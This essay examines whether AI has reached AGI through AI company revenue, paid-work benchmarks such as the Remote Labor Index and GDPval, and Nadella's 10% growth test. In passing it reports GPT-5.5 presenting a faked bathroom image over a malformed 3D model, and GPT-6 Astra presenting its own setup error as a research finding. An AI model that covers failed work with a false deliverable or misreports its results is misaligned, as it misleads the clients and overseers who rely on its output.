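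In late 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Nadella, used revenue to judge whether the AI industry had reached AGI. He argued that knowledge workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so if AI companies had AGI, customers would be willing to pay them trillions for it. Their revenue was far lower, which Patel attributed to the models being far less capable than the workers.

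Revenue is a better measure for this purpose than profit because heavy spending on new data centres doesn't reduce it. The usual figure is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $5 billion in a month has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it took in much less in earlier months.

The latest figures for the two companies vary in quality. Anthropic's come from its share-sale filing. American rules require such a filing to include audited annual accounts, but interim results are normally unaudited, and a run rate isn't part of the audited accounts. OpenAI's figures come from the press. *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* (Gupta) takes the most recent run rate from a Wall Street Journal report, and *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times) relies on one unnamed person for the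 quarterly figure.

| Company | Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Run rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic | Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | Company filing, presumably unaudited |
| OpenAI | Run rate, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | Press report, unnamed source |

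Revenue reports from unnamed sources can be far off. In late September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI later told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to a person quoted in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

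The two companies also count revenue differently. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider that keeps $20, OpenAI would record $80, because it subtracts the provider's share. OpenAI has accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue by recording the full amount customers pay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*.

None of this matters much, because AI revenue is so far below knowledge workers' wages. The two run rates add up to about $131 billion. Even if knowledge workers earned only $10 trillion a year, the low end of what Patel had in mind, that would be 1.3% of their wages. Other AI companies would add something, but revenue would have to grow about 76-fold to reach $10 trillion. Some of the revenue also has nothing to do with replacing workers. Gupta reports that OpenAI's advertising sales on a single day,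 Cyber Monday, implied a run rate of $3 billion.

Revenue has grown fast enough that the gap could shrink quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to almost $4.6 billion in 2025, and the company made nearly four times that 2025 total in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But its quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%, and OpenAI's run rate barely moved between September and November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 during that flat period, on 17 November, but two weeks is too short to judge its effect on sales, particularly as OpenAI had mistakenly undercharged most users for it.

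The main objection to Patel's argument is that wages are the most an employer would normally pay for a replacement, and competition can push the price far lower. The imaginary accounting system sells for $2,100 and replaces $60,000 of work, so its maker receives 3.5% of the wage. At that rate, AI that did $10 trillion worth of human work would bring in $350 billion, and today's $131 billion would pay for about $3.7 trillion worth. Actual prices have been falling too. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it can go lower. It says the cuts increased usage, but a 90% price cut reduces revenue unless usage rises at least tenfold.

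So low revenue alone doesn't prove that AI can't do the work, but it is decent evidence when combined with what customers do. If employers were getting $3.7 trillion of work for $131 billion, they would be saving more than $3.5 trillion a year, which would be hard to hide. They would need far fewer people for the same work, or produce much more with the people they had, and competition among them would lower the prices of what they sell. Some benefits, such as those users don't pay for, could still be missing from the accounts, but it's hard to see how most of a payroll could be.

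## How much paid remote work can AI systems already do unaided?

A more direct way to find out whether AI can replace workers is to give it work that professionals have been paid to do and check whether a customer would accept the result. In a test using freelance projects, the best AI system as of July 2026 did acceptable work on about 16% of them. But in a February 2026 test using tasks from dozens of office jobs, expert graders rated AI's work at least as good as a professional's on 74% of tasks.

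### The Remote Labor Index

The lower figure comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published it in October 2025. The index contains 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work. Together the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raise those averages. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

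The researchers advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, for people willing to sell samples of past work. They recruited 358 freelancers, paid an average of $41 a sample and collected 550 projects, then cut those that were incomplete or unsuitable. They also added a few dozen from elsewhere. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work that the professional delivered. One job was to make five short animations advertising a pair of earbuds, based on a handful of pictures. Another was to build a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that AI developers can't train on them.

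The index leaves out a lot of remote work, so its headline figure isn't the share of all remote work, or even of all freelance work, that AI can do. It includes only projects that one person could finish alone, without talking to the client, and that a judge could assess on the spot in a web browser. This rules out work such as tutoring, customer service and project management. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. The first set of exclusions probably makes scores higher than they would be for remote work as a whole, while the second makes them lower. If the researchers had added 60 writing projects and an AI system had passed half of them, a score of 38 out of 240, or about 16%, would have become 68 out of 300, or about 23%.

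In the test, an AI agent (a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself) receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version. Each decides whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Small flaws are acceptable if the professional's version has similar ones. A project passes if a majority of the evaluators approve the AI's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

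The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although agreement is easier when almost everything fails. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass. Two of them also reviewed AI work from 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections. An evaluation took only 11 minutes on average, which is long enough to notice an empty file but perhaps not a subtle mistake in a floor plan. The researchers expected evaluations to take longer as the AI's work improved.

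Most of the early failures were obvious. In roughly 400 evaluations, 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files or similar faults and 15% were inconsistent. Some had more than one problem. An agent might deliver eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or draw a house that changed from one view to the next. Many agents couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant inspecting a building design or playing a game. They did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and charts that they could make entirely with code.

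### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent at launch, Manus, automated 6 of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. These were mostly small jobs, worth $1,720 in total, or about 1.2% of the value of the whole set. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2%. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

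The first reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score. Clark's (2026) *Import AI 464* and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both put it at 16.1%. The Decoder adds that evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Passing 35 of the 218 would give 16.1%, or 14.6% if the 22 missing projects were counted as failures. By late July the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also showed 15.8%, presumably after some rescoring. The difference between 16.1% and 15.8% is less than one project in 240. Chance matters more. Even if the projects were a random sample of such work, a score of 15.8% would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way.

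The improvement isn't entirely due to better models, because the researchers also gave the agents more time, money and tools. Some of the original agents had a time limit of one hour and a budget of at most $30 a project. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when a task needed it, a powerful graphics chip. A second AI agent also criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The leaderboard has no score for an older model under these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 4.2% came from the models. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same setup, though with a larger budget.

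Cost also affects whether AI is a real substitute. Mazeika and colleagues calculate "autoflation", the fall in the total price of a set of projects if customers use AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply than a person. If there are two projects, priced at $300 and $900, and an AI agent can do only the first, for $12, the total falls from $1,200 to $912, or by 24%. But this calculation leaves out what customers spend on failed attempts. If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150, customers would have paid about $950 for each acceptable piece of work, well above the average of $633 for a professional's work. Most attempts presumably cost less, but someone would still have to check all the results to find the one in six that was acceptable.

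The Center for AI Safety found that its AI judge was too lenient to do this checking in place of people. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model was malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D model in the right software to catch this.

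No automation rate seems to have been published for any model after Fable 5, including GPT-6 Astra and the later versions of Fable.

### Tests on which AI does better

OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, covers more ordinary office work. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment or answering a question about a government savings plan. These experts had an average of 14 years' experience, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and rated the AI's work as better, as good, or worse.

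At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. OpenAI's models had gone from winning roughly 10% of comparisons to 35% in about a year. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% and tying another 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI.

Later scores come from different versions of the test, so they don't extend this series. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tasks for AI developers, listed Claude Opus 5 in September 2026 at 85.6% on the public GDPval tasks and 62.9% on its own extended version. The other leading models on its list also did worse on the extended version. Mercor's tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks. Mercor has a commercial interest in the second explanation.

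Newer models don't always do better either. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on its own adaptation of GDPval. Astra may have stopped too early, since it took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45. OpenAI now has an internal GDPval v2 with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this test, but the figure comes from OpenAI and outsiders can't run the test.

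Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert about two hours. The agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files, and an AI judge checks its answer against a list of required facts. In February, Opus 4.6 had the top score, 30%. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, apparently on a revised version of the test, so the revision may explain some of the difference.

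Agents' Last Exam is another collection of multi-step professional assignments. GPT-5.5 achieved the best early pass rate, 24%, in June 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, and most of the systems tested passed none of the hardest tasks. In November OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5% of the cost per task. The score gives partial credit, so it doesn't show how many assignments either model finished. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113.

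### Why the scores are so far apart

The same model can score very differently on different benchmarks. Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, 22% on Agents' Last Exam and 78.6% on the public GDPval tasks in Mercor's test. Brand and Burnham's comparison of three of the benchmarks helps explain the differences.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts' inventions | Experts' inventions, made harder for AI |
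| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed |
| Typical output | Video, 3D models, designs | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
| Judge | Human experts | Human experts | AI with a checklist |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The length of the work doesn't explain the differences in scores very well. APEX-Agents had the shortest tasks of the three but a much lower top score than GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success was no lower on projects that take people longer, and if anything was slightly higher. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

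The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both supply everything the agent needs, so the gap between their results can't be explained by how fully the task is specified. How fully the task is specified may help explain why APEX-Agents was harder than GDPval, since an agent that has to search through unrelated clients' files can pick the wrong one.

The files and tools probably matter more. GDPval's tasks mostly require reading, research and writing, which language models are good at. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require an agent to operate design software, look at the result and fix what is wrong. Brand and Burnham note that the agents sometimes lacked the usual tools, because programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux computers they were given. A human designer using unfamiliar software would also do worse, but probably by less than 96%.

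The standard for passing also has a large effect. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5's pass rate was 24%, but its average score with partial credit was 42.8%. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. With partial credit, it would score 90% on average. But it would meet all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a client who needs all ten would reject almost two thirds of its work.

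### What a job has that a project lacks

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on these tests wouldn't show that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets one set of instructions and returns the finished work. They expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but mostly as an assistant that does separate tasks, while people spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers now do. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, they argue that a higher score doesn't reliably mean a system will do knowledge work better in practice.

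The original Remote Labor Index leaves out the work of finding out what a client wants. Its standard instructions told most agents not to ask any questions. The freelancers who supplied the briefs had already finished the work, so they knew what information it required. In an ordinary job, the client may want "something more modern" and discover what that means only after rejecting two drafts. Some of the newest models are still weak at this. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

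The tests also start from nothing each time, whereas an employee remembers earlier work. After six months in a job, a designer knows which charts the boss hates and why the company dropped last year's logo, without being told in a brief. The tests include no colleagues either, so an agent never has to persuade another department to send figures or notice that two managers have asked for incompatible things.

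Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. A freelancer who sent a client the fake bathroom picture would have to redo the work, return the money or risk a bad review. In the test, it only counted as one failed project for GPT-5.5. If a company used the agent instead of a freelancer, someone there would have to find the mistake and take the blame for it, so part of the job would remain.

Epoch AI has tested AI systems on its staff's recurring work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch counted this as a failure and would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the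 missing answers as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having seen many examples of Epoch's style. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard.

These tests also come from a single organisation that studies AI, so they can't show how AI would do at a bank or a hospital. They do suggest that the models' problems go beyond video and design software. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

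AI can still replace people at particular tasks. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1%. Colleagues who lose one task to AI can still have a job, and contractors may have other clients.

### Does the speed matter more than the level?

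Those who take the Remote Labor Index as a warning can accept all this and still argue that the scores are rising too fast for today's level to matter much. The best automation rate rose more than sixfold in less than a year. In mid-June 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that the rate had "barely moved" and was still below 5%. Within about three weeks it was around 16%.

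This increase is a good reason not to rely on a single low score, but a weaker reason to assume the trend will continue. The rate doubled about every three months between October and July, and fewer than three more doublings would take it to 100%, the maximum. An unknown part of the increase came from the better setup. The remaining projects may also be harder for AI than those it has already passed. Progress has been uneven across companies too, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro scoring 1.25%, below several older models.

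The larger difficulty is that a fast rise on self-contained projects is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at the rest of a job. If an agent goes from 16% to 90% on the index but still can't tell what a vague client wants, a firm may need fewer designers but still need some. AI could improve at those other parts of the job too. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, frames the economic question as a contest between AI's expanding abilities and people's ability to find new work where they keep an advantage. The index measures only AI's abilities, and only on past projects.

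Mazeika and colleagues think the test may still offer a clue about future work, because an AI that could do all of today's remote work without narrow training for the test would probably have the general skills to learn tomorrow's. This is plausible for a system that scores near 100%. At 16%, it's too early to tell whether the successes come from general ability or from a few kinds of project that happen to suit AI.

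### Which definitions the evidence can test

The evidence is most useful for definitions limited to work on a computer, and it is better for ruling systems out than for confirming that they qualify. Fable 5 fails most of a set of simplified freelance projects, so it doesn't meet Patel's standard of being able to do anything a person can do on a computer, or the Forecasting Research Institute's requirement to outperform top professionals. The newest models haven't been tested on the Remote Labor Index, but their failures on Epoch's tasks are also evidence that they don't meet these standards. Better tools might help systems pass some of the tasks they now fail, but probably not enough to change these conclusions.

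AI systems come closer to meeting looser definitions of AGI. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. GDPval's scores support that conclusion more than the Remote Labor Index's do. The article acknowledges that its definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

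A perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a system was a drop-in remote worker, because none of them follows an agent through months of changing duties with the same colleagues. It would be even weaker evidence that a system met OpenAI's Charter definition or passed Nilsson's employment test, since both include physical work. No score on old projects can establish that a system is transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, because that depends on what happens after firms put the system to use.

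## What did Satya Nadella propose, and what does his test assume?

Nadella proposed his test in the February 2025 interview, in response to a question about Microsoft's sales. Patel pointed out that Microsoft had reported $13 billion a year in AI revenue, which would reach $130 billion in about four years at its current growth rate. He asked what Microsoft would do with all that intelligence, and whether it would need AGI to sell so much. Nadella answered that before looking at Microsoft's revenue, "the first thing we have to observe is GDP growth".

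Nadella said that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect economic growth to match. He dismissed AI companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", which means getting a good score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. "The real benchmark", he said, is "the world growing at 10%". He expected the main winners to be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies that supply it.

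Patel then asked why Microsoft wasn't investing far more. World output is about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in a year, far more than Microsoft's $80 billion of investment. Nadella agreed with the reasoning but said that supply and demand have to match eventually, so he watches how much customers pay to use the models. He was therefore treating growth partly as a guide to how fast Microsoft should build data centres.

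Microsoft also had commercial reasons to like this benchmark, though they don't make it wrong. It was OpenAI's partner and a major investor, and under their contract it stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared AGI. No company could meet a benchmark of 10% world growth just by announcing an AGI milestone. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* adds that Microsoft's cloud business depends on firms in many industries adopting AI.

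### Checking the numbers

Nadella said that he wasn't an economist, and he gave several very different thresholds for growth. He mentioned 10% and 7%, then 5% after inflation for the developed world, before settling on 10% for the whole world.

They are also hard to reconcile. Developed countries produce roughly 60% of world output at market exchange rates. If they grew at 5%, the rest would have to grow at 17.5% for world growth to reach 10% (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 10).

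Nadella also got the current growth rate wrong. He said the developed world was growing at about 2%, and suggested that this was zero after inflation. But the usual figure of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation, so growth of 5% would be about two and a half times the recent rate. The Decoder repeated Nadella's claim without correcting it.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution doesn't fit well either. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by about 1.4% a year from 1780 to 1800 and by about 1.9% a year from 1800 to 1830. Much of this came from a rising population, and output per person grew by only about 0.5% a year. So rich countries already grow at Industrial Revolution rates. The period was revolutionary because growth continued for generations, after centuries in which living standards had barely risen.

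A few countries have grown at around 10% a year for long periods. China did so for three decades after 1978, according to its official figures, and Japan came close from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. Both were catching up by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already used. The United States averaged about 10% between 1933 and 1943, but it was first recovering from the Depression and then arming for the Second World War.

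The world has never sustained growth close to 10%. Its best years since 1960 were between 6% and 7%. China could catch up by borrowing technology from other countries, but the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from, so it would need new technology to produce the same growth.

### Definition, evidence or replacement?

There are three ways to understand Nadella's benchmark. It could be a definition, so that AGI means AI that makes the world economy grow at 10%. It could be a test for AGI, with AGI defined separately, for example as a system that can do most paid work. Or it could be a replacement for the idea of AGI, on the view that what matters is how much richer AI makes people, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

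Little in what Nadella said suggests that he meant to define AGI by growth. When Patel asked him directly whether AGI was a real thing, he had an obvious place to give that definition, but he didn't mention growth.

Growth as a replacement for AGI fits his words best, since he contrasted the AGI milestone with "the real benchmark". Patel's headline presents the interview this way too. (The claim in Patel's introduction that Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI" is also Patel's wording. Nadella doesn't say it in the interview.)

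There is some support for treating growth as evidence. Nadella said that if intelligence became abundant, GDP growth would be the first thing to look for, which is a prediction that could turn out false. But he didn't go on to conclude that AGI doesn't exist because growth is slow. The strict growth test adds that step:

1. If AGI existed, the economy would be growing at something like 10% a year.
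2. The economy isn't growing that fast.
3. So AGI doesn't exist.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is fairly easy to check. The first is much harder to check because it combines claims about the size of AGI's effect, its speed and its visibility in the data. An AGI that raised growth from 2% to 4% would make a historic difference but still fail the test. The effect also has to arrive before anyone applies the test and appear in the official statistics. If any of these claims is false, AGI could exist while measured growth stayed below 10%.

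Suppose a company builds AGI in 2027, when growth is 2%, and growth then rises by one percentage point every year. It reaches 10% in 2035. Until then, anyone who applied the test would wrongly conclude that AGI didn't exist.

A more modest version of the argument treats slow growth as evidence against AGI instead of proof. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely slow growth would be if AGI did exist. Take someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI already exists, and who is 99% sure that growth would be slow without it. If they think AGI would still leave growth slow at this stage with 80% probability, seeing slow growth should lower their estimate only to about 26%:

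*(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 0.26*

But if they think AGI would probably have sped up growth by now, leaving only a 10% chance of slow growth, their estimate should fall to about 4%. So two people who agree on the growth figures can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they disagree about how fast it would change the economy.

Even if AGI would cause 10% growth, growth that fast wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived, because it can have other causes. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil. Ireland's grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper.

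Nadella's test measures growth for the whole world, which reduces this problem because when a patent moves to Ireland, Ireland's gain is offset elsewhere. But a rebound from a deep slump could still raise world growth for a year or two, and so could AI that falls well short of AGI.

### Nadella's reasons to expect a delay

In the same interview, Nadella gave good reasons to doubt that the effect would be quick. Patel asked how fast companies would deploy AI agents that could do remote work. Nadella expected "a real challenge", because companies would have to change their processes. He said that before personal computers, a multinational compiled a forecast from faxes and inter-office memos, and perhaps finished just in time for the next quarter. The whole process changed when people began emailing each other a spreadsheet to edit.

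He thinks office work will need something like lean manufacturing, in which managers keep improving a production process by cutting waste. He expects this to be hard work and take time.

He thought the law might be an even bigger limit. The legal system is built around people, who own property, have rights and are liable for what they do. He said that nobody can currently deploy a powerful AI system unless some person takes responsibility for it, and that no society will let people excuse themselves with "AI did that". Patel suggested that some country might have more accommodating laws. Nadella replied that there would be rogue states and criminals, but that the world already knows how to deal with those.

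He also expected political resistance if the gains went only to the owners of capital. He thought a stable democracy needs a return on labour as well as on capital.

If Nadella is right, a company could build a system that can do any office job, and growth could still stay near 2% for years while firms reorganised and courts decided who pays for mistakes. He therefore can't consistently treat slow growth as proof that no such system exists. But he can still use growth as his benchmark instead of AGI. The delays would then explain why AI hasn't yet produced the growth he cares about, without settling what AI can do.

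### Does 10% growth need AGI anyway?

Patel raised a problem for the replacement reading as well. He argued that 10% growth "really depends on getting something like AGI working". The extra output would be worth tens of trillions of dollars, and the world's wages totalled only about $60 trillion. He didn't see how AI could add that much without automating labour, or at least supplementing it on a very large scale.

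The arithmetic supports Nadella on the size of the change. After five years of 10% growth, a $100 trillion economy would produce about $161 trillion a year, compared with about $110 trillion at 2% growth. The difference, about $51 trillion a year, is nearly as much as all the world's workers earned per year at the start.

Nadella didn't dispute this. He talked instead about how society would have to revalue labour, and suggested people might come to value work such as physical therapy more highly. But if Patel is right, using growth as the benchmark instead of AGI doesn't avoid the question of AGI, because the world couldn't reach the benchmark without AGI or something close to it.

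Nadella could have answered that several narrower kinds of AI together, or workers with much better tools, might produce the growth. Patel's word "supplement" allows for that. A debate between them on this point would have been useful, because Nadella generally describes AI as amplifying human work, and 10% growth would require an enormous amount of amplification.

### What he has said since

Nadella doesn't seem to have repeated or withdrawn the 10% figure, but some of his later statements change how anyone should apply it.

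In November 2025 he told Patel that growth from the Industrial Revolution appeared only after 70 years of diffusion, meaning the spread of new technology through the economy. He thought diffusion that took 70 years then, or perhaps 150, might take 20 or 25 this time. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the growth would appear in the 2040s. On that timetable, slow growth in 2026 would be weak evidence against AGI.

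He also hoped to compress 200 years of the Industrial Revolution into 20, which makes his high threshold easier to understand. An economy that grows at 1.5% a year for 200 years ends up almost 20 times as large. To grow that much in 20 years, it would have to grow at about 16% a year. So 10% is a reasonable figure for a greatly accelerated Industrial Revolution, even though the original was much slower.

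In the November interview, Patel asked Nadella about a human-level model that learned every job in the economy and left its competitors behind. Nadella accepted that if one model saw all the data and kept learning, the contest would be over, but he doubted that this would happen in every field and every country at once. That is a view about competition and doesn't rule out AGI. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in treating the interview as a quiet admission of disbelief.

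At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Nadella separated growth that comes from using AI from growth "driven by capital expenses". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he said that developed countries were mostly seeing the second kind. The distinction improves on the 2025 version of his test, because a boom in data centre construction would no longer count. It also makes the test harder to apply, since it requires working out how much growth came from each source.

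Nadella also made a new prediction at Davos, that GDP growth anywhere would be directly correlated with "tokens per dollar per watt", where tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write. He gave no data for this. He said token prices were halving every three months, which is a 16-fold fall in a year, but no country's growth has risen comparably. Cheap tokens aren't enough by themselves, and Nadella's explanation was that firms still had to do the hard work of changing how they operate.

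By June 2026, Nadella was expressing doubts about GDP. In an essay reposted in Climateer Investing's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026), he recalled how outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies during the first phase of globalisation, even though "the GDP numbers looked fine on the surface". He worried that a few AI systems could do something similar by capturing all the economic returns.

Shrivastava, in *Satya Nadella says AI needs human direction to avoid running in circles*, presents the essay as part of a shift towards economic growth as the industry's "new scoreboard". The passage on globalisation suggests that Nadella also cares about how the gains are distributed. World growth of 10% would meet the 2025 benchmark, but if two companies took most of the gains, the result would still be the future he was warning about.

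In November 2026, after speaking at Microsoft's Ignite conference, Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the arrival of AGI very seriously. He meant this "at an economy level", according to The Verge's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026). He asked what role firms and their staff would have if a model could learn everything they knew, and said of having only capital and no labour, "that's not an economy".

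This sounds different from February 2025, when he was confident that new kinds of cognitive work would keep appearing. He now takes seriously the possibility that they won't, at least if one model comes to dominate. He doesn't claim that AGI has arrived, and he attached no growth rate to the statement.

Microsoft's interests had also shifted by then. In a June interview with The Wall Street Journal, carried in Mint's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026), Nadella criticised a race in which a small group of companies captured the value of AI. At Ignite, Microsoft was offering business customers tools to pick the cheapest model for each task and to run their own models, according to Infobae's *Satya Nadella advirtió que un solo modelo de IA podría dominar la* (2026). Nadella's warning about a single dominant model helps market those tools, though it could also be true.

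## Would AGI have to produce 10 per cent growth?

The strict growth test assumes that AGI would make the economy grow about 10% a year. Economic theory allows for growth that fast but doesn't guarantee it. Some estimates have AI adding less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, while in some models output goes to infinity. These estimates and models differ mostly in their assumptions about how much work would still need people and how much that work would hold back the rest of the economy.

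### Building a workforce

A firm that buys each of its accountants a computer gets a lot more work out of them. A second computer each helps a little, and a fifth probably doesn't help at all. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and they often describe it with an equation:

*output = technology × capital to the power α × labour to the power 1 − α*

In symbols, Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ, where α is between zero and one. If α is 0.4, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 32%. Doubling both doubles output. A country can double its stock of computers in a few years, but doubling its workforce usually takes generations, so labour ends up limiting growth.

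An AI system that could do everything workers do would remove this limit, because companies could simply make more of it. Capital would do labour's part as well, and the equation would shrink to Y = A × K. Doubling capital would then double output, however much capital there already was. The economy would grow like this:

*growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation*

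The simple equation doesn't automatically give 10% growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts a more complicated model with an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year to wear and tear, and has capital worth two and a half years of output. With those numbers, the simple equation gives 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. To reach 10%, the economy would have to invest 37.5% of its output, or produce each dollar of yearly output with $1.33 of capital instead of $2.50. Optimists have the second in mind, since computers have been getting cheaper for decades. At $1 of capital per dollar of output, growth would be 15%.

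AI could also do research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of that stock, so new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Once the stock has doubled, it takes eight times the research effort to keep it growing at the same rate, and the number of human researchers can't keep growing that fast. But if AI does the research, the economy can buy more of it as output grows, and that research raises output further.

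In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), growth can explode if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

A similar loop may have operated for most of history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that world output growth sped up enormously over the last 10,000 years, although output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. For a long time, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers could restart it, because companies could again turn extra output into extra workers. Davidson defines "explosive" growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

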